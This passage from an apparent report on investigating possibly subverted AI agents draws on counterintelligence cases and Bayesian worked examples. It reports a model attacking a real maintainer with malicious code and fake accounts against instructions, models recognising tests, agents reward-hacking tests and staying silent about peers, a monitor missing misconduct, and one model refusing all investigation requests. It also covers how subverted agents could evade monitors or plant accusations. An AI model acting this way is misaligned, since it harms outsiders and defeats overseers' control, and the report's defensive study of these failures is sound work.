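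The analysts also tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The researchers worry that this made their picture of the agents' motives and deception too charitable. The same tendency would be dangerous in routine reviews, because a subverted agent could write a plausible excuse into its record and the AI investigator might repeat it to the human reviewer.

GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have caught one. Some of their checks depended less on the analysts' judgement. For example, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

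A later benchmark measured how much AI investigators miss. It used another message board, which OpenAI agents had set up on an obscure German wiki and which human researchers had already investigated. Twelve AI models each received the wiki's records and had to work out what had happened. No model covered more than 51% of the 38 findings taken from the human investigation.

Models usually did better with more time. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score, which also counted how well it summarised the story, rose from 29% after ten minutes to 49% after two hours. Models had probably discovered some of the missing findings but left them out of their reports. GPT-6 Astra's coverage, for example, rose by six percentage points when the developers asked for a longer report. Because the human report was the answer key, a model got no credit for true findings that the human investigators had missed.

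OpenAI's models were less likely than the others to suggest that the agents came from an AI company's own internal systems. They had the same weakness when the developers changed the records to point to Anthropic, so loyalty to OpenAI did not seem to be the cause. An organisation that relied on these models alone might look for an outside attacker when its own agents were responsible. People can make the same mistake. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the July breach as a customer worried about its own data, and it found evidence of its own agents' involvement only three days later.

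A second model from another developer would help with this weakness, but other models have their own problems. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 refused every request to investigate the wiki, and Opus 5, also from Anthropic, handed over to an older model in five of its six longer runs. An organisation should find out about such refusals before an emergency.

It should also test AI investigators on records of innocent agents. The benchmark rewarded models for matching the human findings but did not directly penalise false accusations, so a high score would not show that a model can be trusted to clear an innocent agent.

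## Investigating a suspect without fixing on the wrong one

When reviewers cannot find an innocent explanation for an alert, they have a suspect to investigate. A reasonable first suspicion can lead to a bad inquiry, as it did when the FBI pursued the CIA officer Brian Kelley for spying that Robert Hanssen had done.

### Why the FBI suspected Brian Kelley

Kelley's job was catching spies. He had broken the case of Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of working for Moscow, but someone warned the Russians before the FBI could catch Bloch in the act. In CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, Kelley recalls that only about seven people at the CIA knew of the case, and that investigators "eliminated everybody but me." He also seemed to know more than anyone else about several other operations that the Russians had uncovered, and he lived a tenth of a mile from a park in Virginia where the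 FBI had seen Russian agents at work.

*A Review of the FBI's Performance* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2003) calls the FBI's initial choice of Kelley "understandable", though it refers to him only as the CIA suspect. He had the right access, and an inquiry has to start with someone.

But elimination works only if the culprit is on the list. Suppose investigators think there is a 70% chance that the leak came from one of seven CIA officers, 10% for each, and a 30% chance that it came from somewhere else. If they rule out six of the officers, the chance that the seventh is guilty is

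0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 25%

An investigator who forgets about the other 30% will be certain that the seventh officer is guilty. Hanssen, who had betrayed the Bloch investigation, was never on the CIA's list, and he lived even closer to the park than Kelley did.

The FBI could not have drawn up a comparable list of its own staff. In 1986 it learned that Moscow had arrested the FBI's two most important KGB sources, and it set up a task force to find out who had betrayed them. The task force found the FBI's document controls so poor that nobody could determine which employees had known about the two men. It investigated no employees, and reported in 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. Poor records had protected the FBI's employees from suspicion, while a short access list at the CIA gave investigators someone to pursue. Similarly, if some agents in a fleet keep full logs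 and others keep almost none, investigators could pursue the agents with full logs and overlook the others.

### When passing a test looks like skill

Investigators secretly searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and watched him around the clock. They then invented a case about a defector and told Kelley he had to take a polygraph to work on it. He passed, but according to his lawyer, John Moustakas, the investigators decided he was an "ice man" who could beat the machine.

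Next, a man posing as a Russian intelligence officer came to Kelley's door, said his friends were worried, and offered to get him out of the country. Kelley reported the visit to a senior FBI official the next morning. Moustakas says the team took this as further proof that Kelley was brilliant, reasoning that he must have seen through the trick.

Moustakas was Kelley's advocate, and David Szady, who ran the investigation, still says the facts justified the focus on Kelley. But the Inspector General also found that the squad became so committed to its theory that it lost some of its objectivity.

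A simple calculation shows what is wrong with the "ice man" argument. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a suspect is subverted. Innocent suspects pass a certain test 99% of the time, and subverted ones pass 80% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the suspect is subverted is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 8.2%

Now suppose that subverted suspects are so skilful that they always pass:

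0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 10.1%

Passing a test counts against a suspect only if the guilty pass more often than the innocent. When nearly all innocent people pass, a pass can raise suspicion by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even if the guilty always pass.

Even together, passing the polygraph and reporting the Russian's visit were at best weak evidence that Kelley was a spy. Suppose the investigators were already 50% sure he was one, and that a loyal officer would pass the polygraph 99% of the time and report the visit 95% of the time. If a spy was certain to do both, the two results should have raised their confidence only to about 52%. If a spy would pass 80% of the time and report the visit half the time, the results should have lowered it to about 30%.

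The investigators were therefore right not to clear Kelley just because he passed a polygraph, especially since Ames had passed his, but they were wrong to treat the pass as evidence against him.

In early 1999 investigators asked one of Kelley's colleagues whether he talked about diamonds or went to strip clubs. Both details pointed to Hanssen, the actual spy, who had taken diamonds from the KGB as payment and spent some of its money in strip clubs. In August they confronted Kelley with a map from his house. It showed his jogging routes, but they believed he had marked the places where he left documents for the Russians. CBS News reports that eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed him, but the CIA suspended him on full pay and he spent the next year and a half at home.

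Passing tests did not clear Kelley. The FBI had offered money in Moscow for information that it hoped would prove his guilt, and it obtained a Russian intelligence file containing a recording of a call by the mole. The voice was clearly not Kelley's, but some investigators argued that he had used an intermediary to make the call, until someone from the FBI recognised the voice as Hanssen's.

### Why the inquiry did not change course

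The Inspector General attributed the squad's certainty partly to Kelley's sometimes ambiguous behaviour and partly to a belief that an "objective and scientific process" had identified him. That belief made a provisional ranking of suspects look like a finding. A monitor's numerical score could mislead people investigating an AI agent in the same way.

Several senior managers doubted that Kelley was the right man. They pressed the squad to finish but did not question its assumptions. The FBI then sent the Justice Department a 70-page report written as if there were no doubt. The managers expected prosecutors to turn the case down for lack of evidence, but the FBI had left weaknesses in the proof and setbacks in the investigation out of the report, so the prosecutors could not judge the case properly. The prosecutors were still reviewing it when the FBI identified Hanssen.

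The omissions were part of a wider habit. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) notes that the FBI had tended not to volunteer unfavourable facts to the Justice Department lawyers who prepared its surveillance warrant applications.

Some warnings also pointed to the FBI itself. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent arrested for spying in 1996, told his questioners they might want to look at Hanssen. Thomas Kimmel, a senior agent who worked on the Pitts case, suspected a second mole in the FBI because the Russians had shown little interest in all that Pitts could have given them. When he raised this in 1999, he was told the authorities were 99.9% sure there was no spy in the FBI.

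Szady says that whenever his team looked at the FBI, the leads pointed back to the CIA. He adds that neither Hanssen's hacking into a superior's computer nor an expensive home improvement would have shown that he was a spy. Each clue was weak on its own, but the FBI needed much less than proof to open a preliminary inquiry, and it never opened one on any of its own employees. CBS News also reports the FBI's later explanation that Hanssen had been directing investigators towards the CIA. This is hard to reconcile with the Inspector General's account, in which Hanssen came across the investigation only in the spring of 1999, long after investigators had settled on the CIA, and wanted to save the man they were pursuing.

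Hanssen found the investigation by searching the FBI's computer system, where staff had uploaded many of the case documents by mistake. Within a day he knew Kelley's name. This discovery and his debts were the two reasons he started spying again that year.

### Yuri Nosenko and the sources who could not confirm each other

The CIA had reasoned similarly about Nosenko, the KGB defector who contradicted Golitsyn. Nosenko first approached the CIA in 1962 and defected in 1964. Angleton, Murphy and Tennent Bagley, a senior officer in Murphy's division, suspected that the KGB had sent him, and the CIA kept him in confinement for more than three years. By February 1967 the case against him filled about a thousand pages.

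Bagley called his method "mirror reading". John Hart's team, which wrote the 1976 CIA study, searched the thousands of pages that Bagley and his staff left and found no definition of the term. It may have meant taking a defector's statements to mean the opposite.

Angleton's theory was that the KGB might be directing every source, in which case no source could confirm another. That position is at least consistent, but anyone who holds it can never clear a source. Mirror reading went further and treated a source's agreement with others as evidence against him. But honest sources usually agree because they describe the same world, so agreement can add very little suspicion, for the same reason that a passed polygraph could add very little to the case against Kelley.

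Hart's team also thought the suspicion had been improbable from the start. The Soviet Union had often recruited foreigners to spy on their own countries, but there was no record of it infiltrating a major non-communist government with an acknowledged Soviet citizen, let alone a career intelligence officer. A perfect infiltration would leave no record, so this history cannot settle the matter, but it was a better starting point than assuming a plot. Five specialists worked on the case for about six months and found nothing substantial to support the old doubts. The team concluded that Nosenko had been genuine all along, though it conceded that nobody can ever be certain about a defector.

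The CIA had no written criteria for judging whether a defector was genuine. Its officers tended to see each source as either wholly trustworthy or a threat, and seldom considered that an honest one might exaggerate or misremember. The study also lists mistranslation, selective omission of data and deliberate misuse of the polygraph. Angleton preferred to explain his views in conversation, and his staff never wrote a single complete account of the supposed Soviet threat that others could check.

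The study is less convincing about blame. It clears the most senior officials because their subordinates had misinformed them, and credits Helms with ordering a fresh review once he realised this. But the preceding chapter finds errors of judgement "at all levels of command" and rejects the excuse that the evidence was too bulky for a busy executive. Helms could have asked years earlier for a clear statement of the evidence on both sides.

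### A sound lead and the wrong woman

In Norway, investigators had a correct lead but applied it to the wrong person. Golitsyn had told the CIA that the KGB had recruited a woman at the Norwegian embassy in Moscow. In 1965 the Norwegian police arrested Ingeborg Lygren, who had been a secretary at the embassy in the late 1950s and had secretly helped Western intelligence while there. They held her for about three months, then released her for lack of evidence.

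The spy was Gunvor Haavik, who had worked at the embassy until 1956, when Lygren arrived. The police arrested Haavik in 1977, after she had spied for Moscow for more than 25 years.

Lygren's access and dates made her a reasonable suspect, but they fitted Haavik just as well. If five women match a description equally well, each has a 20% chance of being the spy, even if the first one investigators examine matches it closely. The accuracy of a lead and the guilt of a particular suspect are separate questions, and the CIA had confused them before when it forced out Karlow. When the case against Lygren collapsed, the lead was still unexplained, so investigators should have become more suspicious of the remaining women, including Haavik, who went on spying for another eleven years.

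### Clearing an AI agent that may recognise the test

An organisation can test an AI agent far more thoroughly than the FBI could test Kelley. After the cybersecurity tests of July 2026, in which some agents took unsanctioned action, the AI Security Institute replayed the most serious run many times. In that run, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, out of 10 such runs across the seven models.

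Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier work, on a simulated internet so that nobody could be harmed. They added up to 16 notes to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 notes. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did in 3 of 25 runs.

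But when the researchers stopped the model and asked, it usually acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions, so an agent's correct answers in an interview are poor evidence that it will behave correctly at work.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Among Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the apparent improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports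 that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

The table shows how a clean result is weaker evidence of innocence if a subverted agent might recognise the test. It assumes that suspicion was 10% before the test and that innocent agents pass 99% of the time. It also assumes that a subverted agent always behaves well if it notices the test and misbehaves 60% of the time if it does not.

| Subverted agent notices the test | It passes | Suspicion after one pass |
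|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time | 41% | 4.4% |
| 50% of the time | 70% | 7.3% |
| 95% of the time | 97% | 9.8% |

Repeating the same test may not help. If a subverted agent has an independent 50% chance of noticing the test each time, ten passes reduce the suspicion to about 0.3%. But if half of all subverted agents always notice this kind of test and the other half never do, ten passes reduce it only to about 6%. Ten different tests are therefore usually more informative than one test repeated ten times.

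A clean result is still never evidence of guilt in this table, since suspicion falls in every row. Noticing a test is not in itself a sign of guilt either, because an innocent agent may be just as good at it. When an agent recognises a test, investigators should give the result little weight and look for other evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay analysis because it recognised the simulation too often.

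That model also shows how a bad result can mislead. In the invented scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it said its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently if it believed the targets were real. Investigators still should not dismiss such behaviour, because models sometimes make the same claim during real work. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated while it was attacking them.

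An agent's reason for passing matters too. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these scenarios, but the reasons it gave for stopping were mainly practical obstacles, so it might go further if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. This is more reassuring, though it may have reasoned that way because it suspected a test.

A clean test result is stronger evidence when the suspect cannot easily tell that it is being tested. The sabotage tests that Souly and colleagues described in April 2026 used situations that models could not reliably tell from real deployment. Logs of ordinary work are useful for the same reason, provided the suspect could not alter them.

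### Deciding in advance what would clear the suspect

Before each test, investigators should write down how likely each result would be if the suspect were subverted and if it were innocent. The numbers will often be guesses, but recording them makes it harder to reinterpret a result afterwards. If the FBI had recorded that a loyal officer would almost certainly report the man posing as a Russian, it could hardly have treated Kelley's report as a sign of guilt. A test isn't worth running if investigators cannot name any result that would lower their suspicion.

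Written expectations also protect against dismissing a suspicion too easily. In 2004 an FBI analyst saw that a colleague, Leandro Aragoncillo, had searched the case files for "Philippines" and "corruption", terms unrelated to his group's work. The security officer doubted there was a problem, reasoning that a spy would not make the search on a screen anyone walking past could see. Aragoncillo later pleaded guilty to passing national defence information to Philippine officials. The officer should have asked how often an innocent analyst would make that search, as well as how often a spy would make it in public.

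Järviniemi and colleagues gave an AI reviewer good instructions for weighing evidence. The reviewer had to judge whether Mythos 5 had found any sign that the maintainer was connected to the exercise. It had to ignore Mythos 5's own explanations and ask, for each result from Mythos 5's tools, how much more or less likely a connection would make that result. The reviewer could count missing evidence only if one explanation clearly predicted that the evidence would be there.

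The reviewer found evidence against a connection in 18 of 25 runs, evidence for one in a single run, and nothing either way in the other six. Yet as the attack went on, Mythos 5 claimed more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers about the maintainer, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human developers keep one. In a few answers it treated agreement between independent sources as a sign of fakery, much as Bagley had. An AI investigator could defend its first suspect with equally bad arguments, so someone needs to check its reasoning as well as its conclusion.

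### Keeping other explanations open

Suppose a monitor reports that an agent sent customer records to an outside address. Investigators think there is a 50% chance that the agent is subverted, a 25% chance that another agent used its login, and a 25% chance that the monitor misread the record. They replay the agent's task as a test, which a subverted agent would pass 70% of the time and an innocent one 99%. The agent passes. They then check the network log, which shows 98% of real transfers. When there was no transfer, the log wrongly shows one 5% of the time.

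| Explanation | At first | After the clean replay | If the log shows no transfer | If the log shows a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is subverted | 50% | 41% | 3% | 57% |
| Another agent used its login | 25% | 29% | 2% | 41% |
| The monitor was wrong | 25% | 29% | 95% | 2% |

The replay changes little because all three explanations predict a pass. The log is much more informative because it can distinguish a monitoring error from a real theft. Even if it confirms the theft, there is still a 41% chance that the culprit is another agent, so the next step should be to find out who was using the login rather than to investigate the original suspect more closely.

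The list should also include an entry, with a probability above zero, for causes nobody has thought of. In the Kelley case, that entry would have covered a spy outside the CIA.

### A separate reviewer, and scrutiny of the investigators

Eight doubters on the FBI's team could not change the direction of the case, so a reviewer needs some authority. A reviewer who did not choose the suspect should be able to see all the evidence, require further checks, and attach objections to any report to decision-makers. After the Hanssen case, the Inspector General recommended that Justice Department prosecutors participate fully once an investigation focuses on one person, and that a senior official from the CIA or another agency hold a post in the FBI section that hunts spies. By 2007 the FBI had asked the CIA for such an official. Outsiders increase the risk of a leak, but in this case the leak came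 from Hanssen, who already worked for the FBI.

Preparing for an outside review can expose gaps in an internal investigation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems. Only while gathering records for METR did staff discover that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case.

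Investigators should also examine the monitor and the people responsible for it. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of those cases, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Investigators therefore cannot clear an agent just because a monitor that tends to accept its explanations did not flag it. The team that built the monitor and the team that deployed the agent may each prefer to blame the other's system, so neither should decide the case alone.

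The FBI found this kind of self-scrutiny difficult even after the Hanssen case. The DOJ's Office of the Inspector General had asked for a permanent unit that only looked for spies in the FBI. The FBI created a unit but gave it two other programmes to oversee, and disagreed that it should work only on the FBI's own staff. The FBI also adopted a rule removing people from an inquiry if they had an interest in its outcome. When the Inspector General's office objected that this was too vague, the FBI revised the rule to cover anyone whom supervisors judged to have a close personal relationship with the suspect.

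Finally, investigators have to keep their records where no possible suspect can access them. Hanssen, the spy the FBI was looking for, could follow the search on his office computer. If investigators keep their notes in a memory shared with the agents, a subverted agent could read which test is coming and behave well until it is over.

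## Handling accusations that agents make against each other

Agents that work alongside a suspect may see things that no monitor looks at. The FBI lost a good lead when it ignored a report from Hanssen's brother-in-law, who knew about the cash in the drawer. In a fleet, an agent may read a teammate's messages or take over its half-finished code. But agents may keep quiet about what they see, suspect the wrong teammate, or repeat a false accusation that an adversary has planted.

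### Whether agents report what they see

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put three copies of one model in a team chat with a fourth agent that followed a script. Each of the three had a coding task that it could not complete honestly, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. In one third of the teams, the fourth agent announced that it had cheated by writing the expected answer into its code.

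Only about 30% of the agents that could read this admission reported it. The two Claude models reported it roughly 87% to 97% of the time, and the other five models 0% to 20%. Telling agents that a human auditor reviewed the chat made no significant difference. About two-thirds of the agents in these teams also cheated on their own tasks, so many potential reporters had done the same thing.

The experiment measured willingness to report, since the cheating was in plain view. It still shows that silence is stronger evidence against cheating from some models than from others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has openly cheated, and its teammate never makes a false report. The teammate's silence lowers that chance to about 1% if it reports cheating 90% of the time, but only to about 9% if it reports cheating 10% of the time.

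Training can also change how often a model reports. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tested a model at several points during training on collective rewards. In one scenario, at every point, at least 99% of the simulated engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report, but the share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, then recovered to 68%. On another measure, the share of runs in which any agent reported to the evaluations team fell from 77% to zero and stayed there. An organisation that relies on peer reports should therefore remeasure the reporting rate whenever it changes the model.

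### Whether suspicion falls on the right agent

*HBEE* (Ferrel, 2026) simulated an office of 100 AI agents, all running on one small model, that posted messages in shared channels and could name colleagues they suspected. In most of the 100 runs, 95 of which were valid, one agent was a mole secretly trying to steal information. Ferrel had predicted that colleagues would suspect a mole more than an innocent agent, but the median mole drew no suspicions, while the median innocent agent, taken from runs with no mole, drew two.

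Counting suspicions would score only about 0.15 on the accuracy scale used for the polygraph, where guessing scores 0.5. In runs with an ordinary mole and no sharing of suspicions, the mole's median rank by individual suspicion score was 51st out of 100, about what chance would produce.

Ferrel concludes that a cautious mole attracts less suspicion than an innocent colleague, and that letting agents share their suspicions is counterproductive against such a mole. The experiment's design supports neither conclusion. The main comparison pools 20 ordinary moles with 20 cautious ones, so the result may have nothing to do with caution. The comparison also cannot measure the effect of sharing, because all 40 moles came from runs in which agents did not share suspicions. The innocent agents came from separate runs, so moles may not have drawn less suspicion than the colleagues they worked with.

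In a direct comparison, again without shared suspicions, cautious and ordinary moles differed by an average of about one place in the ranking. Ferrel treats this as evidence that caution makes no difference, but the data are compatible with a shift of 16 places in one direction or 10 in the other.

The simulated office also failed a realism check that Ferrel had set in advance, based on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone communicates equally and approaches 1 when a few people account for nearly all the contact. The simulation had a coefficient of 0.21, compared with 0.73 for a large set of real company emails. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is five times what the check allowed. In a real office, or a fleet where a few agents coordinate the rest, suspicion might concentrate on the busiest agents.

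The runs without a mole may provide the most useful result. If a typical innocent agent draws two suspicions, an office of 100 agents with no mole produces roughly 200 accusations. An organisation that investigated whoever had the most accusations would therefore always have a suspect, even when every agent was innocent.

### What happens when agents are told to watch each other

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) measured the cost of mutual suspicion in chess. Four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed each move and voted on it. In some games one of the four was an imposter that argued for weak moves, and in some the researchers warned every agent that there might be an imposter. The table gives the team's median final position over 20 games, in hundredths of a pawn, where higher is better.

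| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No imposter | +198 | +46.5 |
| Imposter with early strategies | −116 | +72 |
| Imposter with improved strategies | −284.5 | +145 |

When there was no imposter, the warning left the team about one and a half pawns worse off. Honest agents accused each other, and some accused themselves. When one member was honest but weak at chess, the others decided it was the imposter. An agent that makes mistakes can look much like a subverted one, so agents may mostly suspect their least capable peers.

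With an imposter present, the warning helped a great deal. Whether to give it therefore depends on the base rate. Treating the medians as if they were averages, the warning costs 151.5 points when there is no imposter and gains 429.5 against the improved one. It pays only if the chance that a team contains an imposter is above

151.5 / (151.5 + 429.5) ≈ 26%

The figure is about 45% against the earlier imposter. Few organisations would expect a quarter of their teams to contain subverted agents unless they already had evidence of a common cause.

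Le Mercier and colleagues also asked the same Gemini model to judge complete discussions as an outside observer. It missed 61% of the imposters, and 30% of its accusations were false. If a quarter of the agents it judged were imposters, an accusation multiplied the odds that an agent was guilty by about seven. Where only one agent in 1,000 is subverted, the same accusation would raise the probability that the accused agent is subverted from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

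A small separate model, trained on examples of imposters, did much better, but only when the agents never saw its results. When it could silently remove an agent, it removed the imposter in 89% of games and removed one honest agent across all 20 games, and the median position rose to +262. When the researchers showed its scores to the agents, the median was +30.5. The scores were nearly always zero in games without an imposter, but some agents took a teammate's zero as proof of good chess, and others took it as a sign of guilt.

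These results come from one model and one game, in which the outside judge could read every relevant word. In real work, a teammate may know something that the transcripts don't include. The findings therefore support letting agents report what they have seen to a separate system, but not asking them to search for suspects among themselves.

### Planted accusations and la bleuite

An adversary can turn an organisation's vigilance against it by supplying false accusations, as French officers did during the Algerian war of independence (1954–1962). The affair, la bleuite, was named after the blue overalls of the former insurgents who worked for a French captain, Paul-Alain Léger.

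The insurgents had good reason to fear infiltration, because Léger had turned several of their members into double agents. Around the start of 1958 he arrested a young woman, Roza, told her there were traitors among the insurgents, and let her see a letter bearing the insurgents' official stamp. After her release she returned to the insurgents in Kabylia, a mountainous region east of Algiers. Ahcène Mahiouz, an insurgent captain, already distrusted her because someone had seen her walking with Léger. Under interrogation, she named an insurgent officer as a contact. Mahiouz's men then tortured suspects into confessing and naming others, whom they arrested in turn. BookBeat's *Opération Bleuite, infiltration et d'intoxication pendant la Guerre d'Algérie*, a short description of a book on the affair, adds that the French passed lists of supposed collaborators to insurgent leaders.

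Colonel Amirouche, who commanded the insurgents in Kabylia, came to believe in a vast plot. He stopped recruitment and ordered the arrest of young people arriving from Algiers. He was particularly suspicious of educated people, including students, doctors and teachers. In August 1958 he warned other commanders, and the purge spread to a neighbouring district, where the insurgents killed about 500 people.

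Estimates of the death toll range from under 500 to more than 4,500. The lowest comes from papers that the French found on Amirouche's body in 1959. They record 542 people tried, 54 freed and 152 sentenced to death. Most of the other 336 died under torture. In The Press' *Massacre in Algeria* (1958), a secretary who had fled to the French puts the deaths at more than 700 since June, and French troops report finding over 400 bodies. Another account gives about 1,800 executions, and French officers estimated 3,000 to 4,000 deaths. BookBeat gives the highest figure, more than 4,500, without stating a basis.

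Some of these figures cover only Kabylia and others cover the whole insurgent army, which explains part of the gap. The French also had a reason to publicise a high number. Amirouche's papers are the nearest thing to an internal record, but they would leave out anyone killed without a trial. Even by the lowest estimate, the insurgents killed hundreds of their own members.

Golitsyn had inferred most of his suspects from general patterns, whereas Léger supplied false evidence to cause a purge. The insurgents had reason to doubt the signs of treason Roza had seen, because an officer with real informers would normally hide their identities from a prisoner he was about to release. But clearing everyone the French had incriminated would also have been a mistake, because an adversary can protect a real spy by putting his name on an obviously false list. The insurgents needed evidence about each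 person that came from neither Léger nor torture.

Planting an accusation in a fleet could be much easier than capturing and releasing someone. An attacker would only have to claim that a particular agent has leaked data, in a place where other agents will read it, such as a web page or a shared memory. A subverted agent could also accuse the teammate that was about to expose it. If the organisation automatically suspends any agent that its peers accuse, the attacker can choose which agents to disable.

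### False reports in reputation systems

Online marketplaces and computer networks have long faced this problem in their reputation systems, which combine ratings of each member into a score. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) credits Dellarocas (2000) with distinguishing unfairly high ratings ("ballot stuffing") from unfairly low ones ("bad-mouthing"). In a bad-mouthing attack, someone submits false negative reports to ruin an honest member's score.

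One liar among many honest raters usually does little harm, according to *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014), but a group that colludes can change the result. *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021) describes how a single adversary can act as such a group through a Sybil attack, forging many identities and using them all to submit false ratings. Anyone who can launch 100 agents in a fleet could submit false ratings through all of them without forging any identities.

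One defence is to give more weight to agents whose past reports were accurate. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) applies this to networks of connected devices by discarding ratings from devices whose earlier ratings were inaccurate. The likelihood ratio measures how much weight to give a report. Suppose one agent accuses 60% of its subverted teammates and 1% of its innocent ones, while another accuses 60% of its subverted teammates and 20% of its innocent ones. An accusation from the first agent multiplies the odds that the accused is subverted by 60, and one from the second multiplies them by 3. If one agent in 1,000 is subverted, the accused agent has a 5.7% chance of being subverted in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

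A patient adversary can report accurately for months and then lie once. It can also abandon a bad record by returning under a new identity. New agents have no record, and *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) warns that an arbitrary starting score can lead a system to trust a malicious newcomer or penalise an honest one. In a fleet, where many agents last for only one task, it makes more sense to keep records for the model version and the account that launched the agent than for each agent, since both are harder to replace.

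*To trust or not to trust* (2025) tested automatic removal based on the accused agent's own record. The system removed any agent if checks had flagged more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. It caught every attacking agent and, in runs without an attack, removed no innocent ones. But an agent that misbehaved in half its messages would never reach the limit. Runs without an attack also can't show whether an adversary could get innocent agents removed.

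A second defence is to require evidence that does not depend on the reporter. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) simulated agents that gossip about who cooperates. Two colluding agents never cooperated, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the models tested, the honest agents still did better than the colluders, because capable agents compared reports and discounted the false ones. Honest agents also sometimes criticised cooperative ones by mistake. This was an easy case because the colluders' behaviour always contradicted what they said. False reports from a saboteur that does good work most of the time would be harder to discount.

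*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing in the public interest, but only within a system that verifies reports and guards against false ones. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes giving an agent a bounty for reporting a violation once an overseer has confirmed it. This check removes the reward for inventing an accusation, but agents still have an incentive to flood the overseer with weak ones.

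The third defence is to charge for reports that prove false. Suppose an agent earns B for a confirmed report and loses C for a false one. If it cares only about this reward, it will report a teammate only when its confidence is above

C / (B + C)

With a charge four times the bounty, the agent will report only if it is at least 80% sure. This would stop most careless accusations but also suppress weak evidence that could be valuable when combined. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) identifies a similar drawback, which is that reporting costs make it harder for honest reporters to establish a reputation. An organisation could reduce the problem by charging only for fabricated evidence, not for honest mistakes. Even then, the charge will work only on agents whose training makes them respond to it, and it will not deter an outsider who has hijacked someone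 else's agent.

### When ten accusations count as one

Suppose one agent in 1,000 is subverted. A copy of a certain model accuses a subverted teammate 70% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 7. A single accusation from that copy raises the chance that the accused agent is subverted from 0.1% to about 0.7%.

Now ten copies accuse the same agent. If each has examined separate evidence and reached its conclusion independently, the likelihood ratios multiply:

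7^10 ≈ 282 million

The accused agent is then almost certainly subverted. But if all ten copies have read the same message, and copies of this model always respond to it in the same way, the other nine accusations add no evidence. The likelihood ratio is still 7, and the chance that the agent is subverted is still 0.7%.

The organisation usually does not know which case it faces. Suppose there is a small chance that a planted message would make all ten copies accuse the agent, whether or not the agent was subverted. Otherwise, the copies judge independently.

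| Chance of a planted message | Likelihood ratio of ten accusations | Chance that the accused is subverted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 282 million | Over 99.999% |
| 0.01% | 283 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 29 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 3.8 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.1% |

If there is a 1% chance of a planted message, ten accusations are weaker evidence than one accusation that is certain to be independent. This is partly because independent copies would rarely be unanimous. Each misses a subverted agent 30% of the time, so ten would all accuse it less than 3% of the time, whereas a planted message would produce ten accusations every time.

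The evidence is mixed on whether copies of a model respond alike. In experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues, two agents on the same model usually failed together, but Le Mercier and colleagues found that identical agents drew very different conclusions from the same report. Neither result measures how often copies would repeat a planted accusation, so assuming they always agree is a worst case.

An organisation should therefore count the sources of an accusation rather than the accusers. It can ask each accuser for the action or log entry behind its report, then check which messages the accuser had read beforehand. If all ten accusers cite the same message, the organisation should find out who wrote it. If one reports seeing the accused agent upload a file, the organisation can check the network log instead of relying on any agent's opinion. Two independent accusations would give a likelihood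 ratio of 49 and a 4.7% chance that the agent is subverted. Ten accusations copied from one message would be weaker evidence than this if there is a 0.1% chance that the message was planted.

This does not justify assuming that every agreement has a common source, as the CIA mistakenly did with its Soviet informants. The organisation can test for one by giving the underlying evidence, without the message, to fresh copies and to a different model. The case is stronger if they also accuse the agent; otherwise, the message probably caused the accusations.

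### When the accused agent agrees

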